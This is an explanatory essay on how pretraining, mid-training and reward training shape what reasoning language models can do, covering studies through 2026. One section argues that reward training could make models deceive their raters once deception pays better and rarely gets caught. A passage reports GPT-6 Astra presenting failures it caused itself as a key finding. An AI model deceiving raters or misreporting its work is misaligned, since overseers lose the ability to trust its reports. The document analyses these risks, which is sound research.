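In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each of these problems presented 2 to 10 arithmetic operations as a story, for example about animals in a zoo. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the answer did not count.

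The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but the gain depended heavily on which problems were used for training. Problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. The pretrained model could solve some of these within 128 attempts, so it had successes to learn from. Training on them also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved.

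This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests cover material common in pretraining, so a base model can solve many problems if it has enough attempts, while synthetic tasks leave it more to learn. Training on problems that are much too hard does not help, because all the model's attempts fail.

A second experiment measured how much exposure a model needs before reward training can extend a skill. Pretraining included problems of every length in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. The researchers varied the share of the second kind in the pretraining data, then gave the models reward training on both kinds. The models did not learn to solve longer problems in the second kind of story when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations.

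The examples could be simple, but the model needed a fair number of them. If the shares refer to tokens, even the 0.1% share, which was too small to work, is about 10 million tokens. The 1% threshold applies to small models and one type of generated problem, so it may be very different for a large model trained on ordinary text. On longer problems, the models' correct solutions often had structures unlike those in the familiar stories, so they were doing more than copying old solutions and changing the nouns.

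Mid-training also made reward training more effective. With the same total computation, models mid-trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations before reward training did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models given reward training alone.

### Ring-Zero

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to two much larger base models, one with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 63 billion for each token, and one with 104 billion, of which it uses 7.4 billion. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the response followed a prescribed layout.

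After 3,600 steps of the first stage, the larger model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems and 83.3% of AIME 2025 problems on a single attempt. The smaller model reached 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps. Scale therefore made reward training faster and more effective. But when the researchers fine-tuned the smaller base model on answers from a reward-trained model, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024. So it was large enough to do much better on these problems than it had learned to do from its own attempts during reward training.

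Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in training to see whether the model was gaining new abilities. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", and suggest that each side of the debate has described one part of the process.

The evidence for discovery is ambiguous. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, so some of the early rise may have come from learning to write complete solutions in the required format. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" after pretraining, which fits the idea that reward made very rare solutions more common rather than creating new ones.

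The first stage was also designed to favour long answers. Its loss adds up the contributions of an answer's tokens without dividing by the answer's length, so a long correct answer has more total influence than a short one. The researchers chose this loss because the base model's answers were short, and they gradually raised the maximum length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. In a test on the smaller model, dividing by length kept answers from growing.

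In earlier experiments with GRPO, dividing by length made wrong answers longer. Both results can be right, because the division also favours short correct answers, and the overall effect depends on which influence is stronger.

Some of the extra length was unnecessary. Answers kept growing even on easy questions the model already got right. Raising the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average but brought little extra reward. In the next stage, the researchers selected the shortest correct answers, removed redundant passages such as repeated checks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 92.3%. Further reward training, this time with the division by length, raised it to 93.5%.

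Tang and colleagues report that five behaviours emerged in the larger model without being rewarded:

- It made humanlike remarks, such as admitting to a "brain fart".
- It organised its reasoning into numbered steps.
- It verified its results, for example by putting them back into the original problem.
- It tried several methods and compared their answers.
- It gave up and guessed when it seemed to be running out of space, which the researchers call "context anxiety".

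They illustrate these behaviours with selected answers but do not measure how often the base model already produced them, so the examples cannot show whether reward training introduced the behaviours or made them more common. Tang and colleagues trace the humanlike remarks to internet forums in the pretraining data. The reward plausibly explains why the model guesses near the limit, since a guess might be correct, unlike an unfinished answer.

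The smaller model needed a specially designed reward to learn to use a structured layout and verify its work, while the larger one did not. This is some evidence that scale matters for these strategies. But the larger model may have already used them more often before reward training, and we can't tell without counts from both base models.

### Agreement about the limits of reward

Researchers on both sides accept that reward training needs some success to build on. Yue and colleagues expect a model's attempts to stay close to what it learned in pretraining. Tang and colleagues are more optimistic but still call pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound". Zhang, Neubig and Yue found no transfer without enough earlier exposure, and Wang, Li and colleagues attribute new abilities to improvements in existing ones.

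With GRPO, for example, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a small amount of outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then resumed reward training.

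Across five models, training that used a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The training also selected problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain. To the extent that they do, the model learned new ways of solving problems from the teacher, and reward training helped it use them reliably.

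Easier problems can give a model its first successes without a teacher. The proof in an earlier section about following chains of points depends on this, as does Zhang, Neubig and Yue's advice to train on problems that a model can solve only occasionally. Researchers still disagree about whether an ability built from such rare successes should count as new.

### How many samples make an ability absent

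Whether reward training seems to have added an ability depends partly on how many times researchers test the starting model for it. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That upper limit is almost 5% after 64 failures, 2.3% after 128, and 0.3% after 1,024.

Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. A researcher who samples 128 answers has a 73% chance of seeing no correct ones, and might conclude that the model lacks the ability. Another who samples 1,024 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, and might conclude that the model has it. If training then raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. The first researcher would report that training added an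 ability, while the second would report that it made an existing one more reliable.

Whether a model seems to lack an ability also depends on the questions used to test it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) trained models to rotate a five-digit string or add three to its first digit, and tested whether reward training could teach them to combine the operations. Before reward training, a Gemma model solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each. But it solved six of 2,000 training questions at least once, also with 64 attempts each. Those few successes among 128,000 answers gave reward training something to reinforce, even though the model had shown no sign of the ability on the test problems.

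## The claim that a training objective limits what a model can do

Researchers who disagree about whether reward training adds abilities mostly agree that it builds on what a model learned from predicting text. Many people believe that text prediction itself sets a limit. They may mean any of four claims:

- A model trained to predict text only predicts text, so it does not understand or reason.
- A model trained on human text cannot do better than the people who wrote it.
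- The objective leaves lasting traces, such as worse results when the right answer is an unusual one.
- Some objectives fail to teach some tasks, however long training lasts.

These claims need different evidence. A model could outdo every mathematician, for example, and still do better on common answers than on unusual ones.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a careful defence of this claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as written words, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A language model trains only on form, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn meaning this way because form does not determine what the speaker intends.

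In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and replies in one person's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with any objects.

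Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how words tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

The octopus has only two people's messages to learn from, whereas pretraining text contains a great deal about sticks, bears and weapons. A language model could therefore suggest sharpening a stick without having seen one. Bender and Koller could answer that the model still would not understand its advice. That may be right, but this objection is about what understanding is and doesn't limit which questions the model can answer.

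Bender and Koller also accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other kinds of data. RLVR arguably provides such data. When a program runs a model's code against tests, the reward depends on what the code does, not on how closely it resembles other code.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that calling a language model "only" a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing a sum carries the one without thinking about either. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. On that view, people are predictors too, and they can still do arithmetic.

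Alexander's evidence from inside a model comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model represents the count as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by rotating one such curve against another. Training for next-token prediction produced this mechanism, which measures a length rather than looking up which word usually comes next. The finding shows that training for prediction can produce real computation, but it concerns one small task and does not show how much of a model's behaviour works this way.

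The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) why prediction might favour a model that tracks the truth. Much text depends on facts about the world, so a model that represents those facts can often predict the text better. For example, a model with one billion parameters can't separately store the sum of each of the 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, but a general method for adding needs far less space.

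However, a model can sometimes lower its loss by predicting false statements. If 80% of the texts that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact, a model minimises its loss by giving the myth a probability of 80% in that context. The model might also represent that the myth is false, because that helps it predict the other 20%, but it can minimise its loss without saying so. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore leave open whether language models have beliefs. They tested two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal activations and found that neither worked reliably on new kinds of sentence, such as negated ones.

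### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution selected for survival and reproduction and produced humans who can do mathematics, which shows that a system selected for one thing can do others. But it also produced jellyfish, which cannot do mathematics, so the comparison with evolution does not show that any particular system has abilities beyond what it was selected for. Researchers have to test a model to find out which abilities it has.

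*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* concedes that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off" because it mixes two levels. Evolution shaped the brain's learning methods, much as AI companies design training methods. Next-token prediction is closer to what a brain does during one lifetime, when it adjusts its connections to predict what it will sense. Alexander still prefers the evolutionary comparison for teaching because few people think of themselves as predictors.

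Text prediction could shape a model's abilities much more closely than reproductive success shapes a person's thoughts, because training and evolution act at different levels. Evolution acts on genes, and a genome is far too small to specify everything an adult knows. Training changes the parameters that store a language model's knowledge, and every token contributes to the change.

A brain also learns while it acts. A child who misjudges the weight of a cup finds out at once and can try again. In pretraining, a model's guesses have no effect on the text it sees next. Reward training is closer to the child's situation, because the model learns from its own answers.

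Alexander goes too far when he writes that every human faculty can be explained by its effects on survival and reproduction. An ability can be a by-product of something that selection favoured, much as spandrels, in Gould and Lewontin's example, are the spaces left over between arches. Advanced mathematics may well be such a by-product. This correction supports his wider case, since it means that an objective can produce abilities that it never favoured.

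### "It cannot surpass the people who wrote its text"

This claim rests on a plausible argument. People wrote the training text, and training makes the model match it as closely as possible, so a perfectly trained model would be only as capable as those people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects the last step. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Its author picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051. A model that reads the page from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

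*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives several more examples:

- A hash function turns a text into a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse. A person can easily compute the code and write it down before the text, but a model that predicts the text from the code has to break the function.
- The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment. The scientists only had to observe it, while the model has to predict it.
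- A person makes a mistake without trying. Predicting exactly which mistake the person will make takes knowledge of how that person thinks.
- A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

Yudkowsky cites a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. Many of those processes are too hard for any human to predict, so the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human level.

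Reviewers on the forum LessWrong mostly accepted this conclusion but disagreed about the reasoning. One objected that the title makes a claim about what GPT models are, while the post only describes the task they train on. Another disputed Yudkowsky's statement that this task is harder than being a human, arguing that being a human has no maximum score either, since people can always get better at predicting and at reaching their goals. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the objective keeps favouring improvement past the human level.

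The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of what a given model will learn from it. For example, a version of rock paper scissors could show each player the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game extremely hard. A model trained on it would probably ignore the encrypted move, play at random and win a third of its games.

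The average in the loss formula has a similar effect on rare, difficult predictions. Suppose one token in a billion is a prime factor that an ordinary model assigns a probability of one in a million. A model that could factor the number would assign that factor a probability close to 1, and its average loss would be lower by about 0.000000014. If commas make up 4% of tokens, raising the model's typical probability for them from 50% to 51% lowers its loss by about 0.0008, more than 50,000 times as much. The objective rewards factoring, but only very weakly, and a limited model has many easier improvements to make first.

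Critics also distinguish two ways a model might be useful. If someone asks how a news story will turn out, for example, the model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict how a careful person would reason about the story step by step and reach an outcome that way. If the second method works better, part of the model's ability comes from steps it learned from people. Chains of thought use the second method, at least before reward training changes them.

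Another argument that models can surpass humans is that a good predictor can extrapolate. A user could ask what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person has ever existed, and the model could work out an answer from what it knows about ordinary people. Sceptics ask where the extra insight would come from. In their view, text is an unusually rich source to learn from because people have already observed the world and condensed what they found into it. To go much further, a model would need new observations, which are slower and more expensive to collect.

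A 2024 chess experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate players can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next move in records of human games. They used only games by players below a chosen rating and did not reward the models for winning. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when sampled at a low temperature.

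Lowering the temperature turns the model's prediction into something like a vote among players, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among six worse ones, at 10% each. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, raising the best move to about 73%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the best move.

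The method fails when many players make the same mistake. If 50% fall into a trap and only 30% find the best move, a low temperature makes the model fall into the trap every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its data. Voting can therefore make a model more reliable than any player it learned from, but it cannot produce a move that none of them would consider.

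### "The objective leaves traces"

A weaker claim is that training a model to predict text affects how well it does different tasks, without capping its performance. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely sequences of words. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

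This behaviour makes sense for a predictor whose decoding is uncertain. Suppose the letters are 100 times more likely if the message is an odd one than if it is an ordinary one, but the ordinary message is 1,000 times more common in text. The ordinary message is then 10 times more likely overall, so the model should favour it. Doing so reduces errors on typical text but gives the wrong answer whenever the message really is odd.

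McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the likeliest messages to 47% for the least likely. Reward training had reduced the effect of a message's likelihood but had not removed it. These models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

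Han, Pari and two co-authors (2025) looked for a similar weakness in programming. In *Position*, they gave six models simple tasks in two deliberately awkward languages. One has only eight single-character commands, and the other, Befunge, arranges its programs on a grid. The prompts explained each language's rules and included examples. The tasks, such as sorting five items, are easy for these models in Python.

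Average accuracy was 12% in the first language and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, most of the models could write Befunge programs that print a two-letter word more than 90% of the time, but they could almost never write programs that compute factorials or Fibonacci numbers. In the first language, o1 did much better than the others, yet it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of algorithms depended on familiar ways of writing them. Some of the failures may simply be due to program length, because sorting takes a much longer program in a language with eight commands than in Python.

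In a larger and more recent test, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists judged ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than models without reasoning training, whose ideas were similar to one another. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect does not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

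These patterns might come from the data rather than the objective. Published papers rarely set out to show that an effect is absent, so a model trained on them by any method might neglect that possibility. People also do better with familiar material, and often miss a misprint because they see the word they expect. To show that next-token prediction is responsible, researchers would need to train models on the same data with different objectives. The differences between GPT-4 and o1, and between Evans's two groups of models, suggest that later training can weaken these patterns.

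### When next-token prediction fails to teach a task

A language model can recover from a mistake by re-checking its work. The popular criticism that errors accumulate, because every token in a long answer is another chance to go wrong, assumes that the model never recovers.

Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) show in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that on some tasks, training never produces an accurate predictor. The cause is teacher forcing, which always gives the model the correct earlier tokens. People who criticize next-token prediction for accumulating errors assume instead that training has produced an accurate predictor, and that mistakes build up only when the model writes on its own.

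Their task is to find a path. Several paths lead away from one starting point and never meet again. The model sees all the links in a random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small case with two paths:

- The links are 9→2, 3→8, 1→6, 3→5, 8→1 and 5→9.
- The start is 3 and the goal is 2.
- The correct answer is 5, 9, 2.

A person would probably work backwards. Only 9 leads to 2, only 5 leads to 9, and 3 leads to 5, so the first step is 5. After that the path has no more branches.

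During training, the model learns something else:

1. To predict the second point, the model sees the correct first point, 5. It only has to find the link that begins with 5, which gives 9.
2. To predict the third point, it sees 9 and finds the link that begins with 9, which gives 2. It soon does this perfectly, without using the goal at all.
3. The first point is the only one that requires planning. The model has to trace the path back from the goal internally before it writes anything, and the loss depends only on the result of this hidden work.
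4. The later points could have taught the model to trace the path, but looking up the next link already predicts them perfectly, so they no longer provide any useful signal.

The model therefore guesses the first point and follows the path it has chosen. With five paths, it reaches the right goal 20% of the time. This problem is hard to see in the training loss. If each path has four points after the start, the model gives the correct first point a probability of 20% and predicts the other three perfectly. Its average loss is 1.61 / 4, or about 0.40, and it gets 80% of individual tokens right.

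Nagarajan and Bachmann observed this failure in transformers and in Mamba, a network with a different design, so the transformer's design probably isn't the cause. The task's difficulty doesn't explain the failure either, because the task is easy to learn by other means.

Nagarajan and Bachmann's remedy is "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier points of the answer with meaningless placeholders. The model can no longer look up the next link from the previous point and has to predict the whole path from the question. The last point is the goal, and finding each earlier point takes one more step back. By learning to predict each point, the model learns part of the method it needs to find the first. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

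Changing the data can also remove the difficulty. If the training answers list the path backwards, from the goal to the start, the model can find each point with a single lookup, and ordinary next-token prediction works. A model that can write out its reasoning could first work out the path backwards and then give its answer in the normal order, much as Ran-Milo and colleagues' model learned to trace chains of equations back from the unknown variable.

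The path-finding result is the strongest evidence that an objective can prevent a model from learning something. It applies to a particular combination of objective, answer format and data, and changing any one of them can be enough to avoid the failure.

### Learning to reason from rewards alone

Failures of this kind lead Han and colleagues to suspect that pretraining on internet text teaches models to exploit correlations between tokens, and that later reward training cannot fully undo this. In their view, pretraining leaves the model in a local minimum, where every small change makes it worse even though a much better solution exists further away. They propose teaching reasoning with rewards from the start.

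Han and colleagues compare this proposal with the history of Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from rewards, while its successor AlphaZero learned from rewards alone and played better. Because AlphaZero also differed in other parts of its design, the researchers ran a comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. One program learned only from rewards. Others started by imitating games by 100 top players, and some of these were then trained on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from what they had learned.

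| Opponent of the program trained only with rewards | Its win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a weak penalty | 66% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a strong penalty | 92% |

The win rates show that staying close to human play can limit how well a program plays. But much of the disadvantage depended on the strength of the penalty, which developers can choose. Han and colleagues accept that the two approaches could end up equally good at Go without the penalty and with unlimited training. They expect a language model trained without the penalty to learn to earn reward with meaningless text. Some researchers still omit the penalty, as Kou and colleagues did with OLMo-3.

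Learning from scratch is also much easier in Go. A random player makes legal moves and wins some games, while random tokens almost never form a correct answer. Han and colleagues agree that learning natural language from rewards alone is not feasible. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use only a few tokens, and moving to language once the model has learned some general habits of reasoning.

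One of Han and colleagues' examples suggests a less drastic change. A model that trains on "3 × 4 = 12" might memorise the answer, whereas one that trains on "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12" has a better chance of learning the method. The objective is next-token prediction in both cases, and only the text differs. Mid-training on worked solutions follows the same idea, so some of the weaknesses they attribute to the objective may come from the data.

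### The mathematical results of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single case, and most of the others were general proofs.

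On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The code proves a stronger statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Claude's attempts at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages.

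Progress was also fast. In mid-2025, the headline achievement was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have since solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this is unprecedented in the history of science.

These results refute the claim that a model built on human text cannot surpass the people who wrote it. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied one. That proof relied heavily on Alpöge's expertise, as he guided Claude through repeated attempts. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because almost all of them came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine.

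They do not refute the narrower claim that text prediction alone cannot take a model beyond human level. The leading models had reward training as well as pretraining, and mathematics suits reward training unusually well. A program can check a proof without knowing it in advance, so a model can keep learning after it has used up what people have written. The objection that a model needs slow and expensive observations of the world is also weak in mathematics. Researchers still have to rely on experiments such as the one with chess for evidence about prediction alone.

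The claim that a next-token predictor cannot reason is hard to defend if it is meant to rule out difficult mathematics. A supporter of Bender and Koller could answer that a system can produce a valid proof without knowing what it means, because Lean checks only whether symbols follow one another according to the rules. But if handling form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, being limited to form does not prevent a model from doing mathematics at the highest level.

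The other two claims still hold. A model can solve famous problems and still do worse on unlikely answers, and the October release contained not even a partial result for more than 90% of the attempted problems. The path-finding failure also still holds, because it concerns training with one objective on one answer format. The systems that solved these problems were trained with other objectives and could write out their reasoning at length.

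### New results from old ideas

Some researchers now accept that models can find new results but doubt that they can find new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

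*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case of poor judgement in an earlier round of the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In general, the systems did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

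Epoch AI has also asked agents to invent a training method. It compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that the agents had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that the agents' best efforts achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The comparison is demanding because it sets the agents against one successful human idea and leaves out the human attempts that failed.

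In a much larger experiment, 936 agents did research for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, concludes that they checked results reliably but produced few new ideas. In the first participating laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being required to.

In mathematics, old and new ideas are hard to tell apart. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In it, Roman Sauer writes that two of the solutions replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, a trick of his own that he had used in an earlier paper. He writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians themselves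 have only a few tricks, which they use again and again.

Reusing ideas is therefore compatible with producing important results, and it may not distinguish models from people as sharply as the experiments with research agents suggest. Training a model to predict text may well make it favour common ideas, as Evans's findings about models without reasoning training suggest, but reward training could also explain the pattern. Developers can easily reward a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, whereas no program can reliably score the originality of a research plan. The models are strongest where work can be scored automatically, as one would expect if the available rewards mattered more than text prediction.

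## What can be predicted from a training objective

Models do best on work that a program can score, so a model's training objective gives forecasters some idea of what it will learn. In 2023 an AI researcher proposed that if a capability would lower the training loss, it will probably appear in future models, even if current ones show little of it. This rule builds on scaling laws, the finding that larger models trained on more data reach a predictably lower loss.

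### Capabilities that would lower the loss

The rule fits several abilities that models already had by then. One is in-context learning, or picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the parameters. If a page lists English words with their French translations, a model that recognises the pattern can predict the next translation better than one that treats each line separately. Researchers have linked one form of in-context learning to a bend in the training loss curve. Judging whether evidence supports a claim also fits the rule, as does arithmetic, because some training text contains sums.

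The same reasoning can predict weaknesses. Because GPT-4 was trained to predict text, McCoy and colleagues expected it to decode likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones, and it did.

The rule also implies that next-token predictors will learn some planning. People usually plan what they write, and novels and histories describe people pursuing goals, so a model that can represent plans should predict such text better. But ordinary next-token training never taught models to plan the first step in Nagarajan and Bachmann's path-finding task, even though doing so would have cut the loss from about 0.40 to zero. Factoring large numbers would also lower the loss, but by less than almost any other improvement. Predicting whether a model will learn a capability therefore requires estimating how much the capability would lower the loss and whether a series of small parameter changes leads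 to it.

The researcher who proposed the rule also listed exceptions to it. The loss may stop falling before a model needs the capability, or other capabilities may lower the loss just as well. A network's design also limits what it can do, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it writes each token.

### When a complex method overtakes a simple one

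The rule explains chains of thought less well. In early experiments, writing out intermediate steps lowered the accuracy of small models and helped only very large ones. This case fits a second rule, that complex methods tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data.

In the earlier table, a model that gets 80% of steps right solves 33% of five-step problems, and one that gets 90% right solves 59%. If both models solve 40% of these problems by answering directly, writing out the steps lowers the first model's accuracy and raises the second's. Writing out the steps becomes the better method once per-step accuracy passes about 83%, even if that accuracy improves gradually.

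People switched models to chains of thought by learning to ask for intermediate steps. Training can also cause a switch inside a network, when a more complex internal feature begins to predict the text better than a simple one. Forecasting when a switch will happen requires measuring how fast both methods are improving, which the objective does not tell us.

### Deception as a threshold

The researcher used both rules to argue that future models might deceive the people who rate their answers. He defined deception as misleading the rater instead of doing the task because misleading the rater earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent.

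In his example, raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the rater misses the deception, and it gets 1 if the rater catches it. If deception goes undetected with probability q, its average score is

6.5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 5.5 × q

Deception averages more than 6 only if q is above 5 / 5.5, or about 91%. At 90% it averages 5.95, and at 92% it averages 6.06. If models always took the option with the higher average, a model at 90% would never deceive and a model at 92% always would, so testing the weaker model would give no warning that the stronger one deceives.

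The change would be more gradual in practice because some questions make deception easier than others. Suppose q is spread evenly between 70% and 90% across questions, so that deception never raises expected reward. If q then rises by five percentage points on every question, deception raises expected reward on about 20% of them. After another five points, it does so on about 45%.

The example shows which option is best for a given q, but training may not reach it. Early in training, a model might succeed at deception only half the time. Deception would then earn an average reward of 3.75, which is 2.25 less than honesty, whereas at a 92% success rate it earns only 0.06 more. Under the natural-gradient rule, undoing one step from the earlier stage would take nearly 40 steps at the later stage. Deception could therefore stay rare long after it began to earn more than honesty. A model that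 was already good at deception when reward training began would skip the stage that discourages it.

### Why guessing pays

Some predictions require little more than knowing the scoring rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, so guessing has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point.

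Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers encourage confident guesses by tuning models to do well on such tests. The usual RLVR reward scores answers the same way.

To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. Answering then earns

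p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

The paper gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscored a bold one would depend on the penalty, and developers could not agree on which was best.

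The same arithmetic applies to the deception example. If a rater scored caught deception −10 instead of 1, deception would have the higher expected reward only if its chance of success were above 97%.

We can predict from the scoring rule which behaviour training favours, but not how quickly it will spread. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 more on average than "I don't know". In the one-strategy model with natural-gradient steps and a step size of 1, guessing would go from 1% to 50% of answers in about 18 steps. On a question about someone's birthday, where a guess scores only 0.0027 more on average, it would take about 1,700 steps.

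Current models do often guess without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They also hedged 11.1% of their right ones, so doubt was a weak sign of error. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a person judging only by the hedging would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When questions left out necessary information, such as which person or thing they were about, only 27 of 471 attempts to answer stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. These results fit the argument about scoring, but the study does not show that scoring caused them. Models may also have learned a confident tone from their training text.

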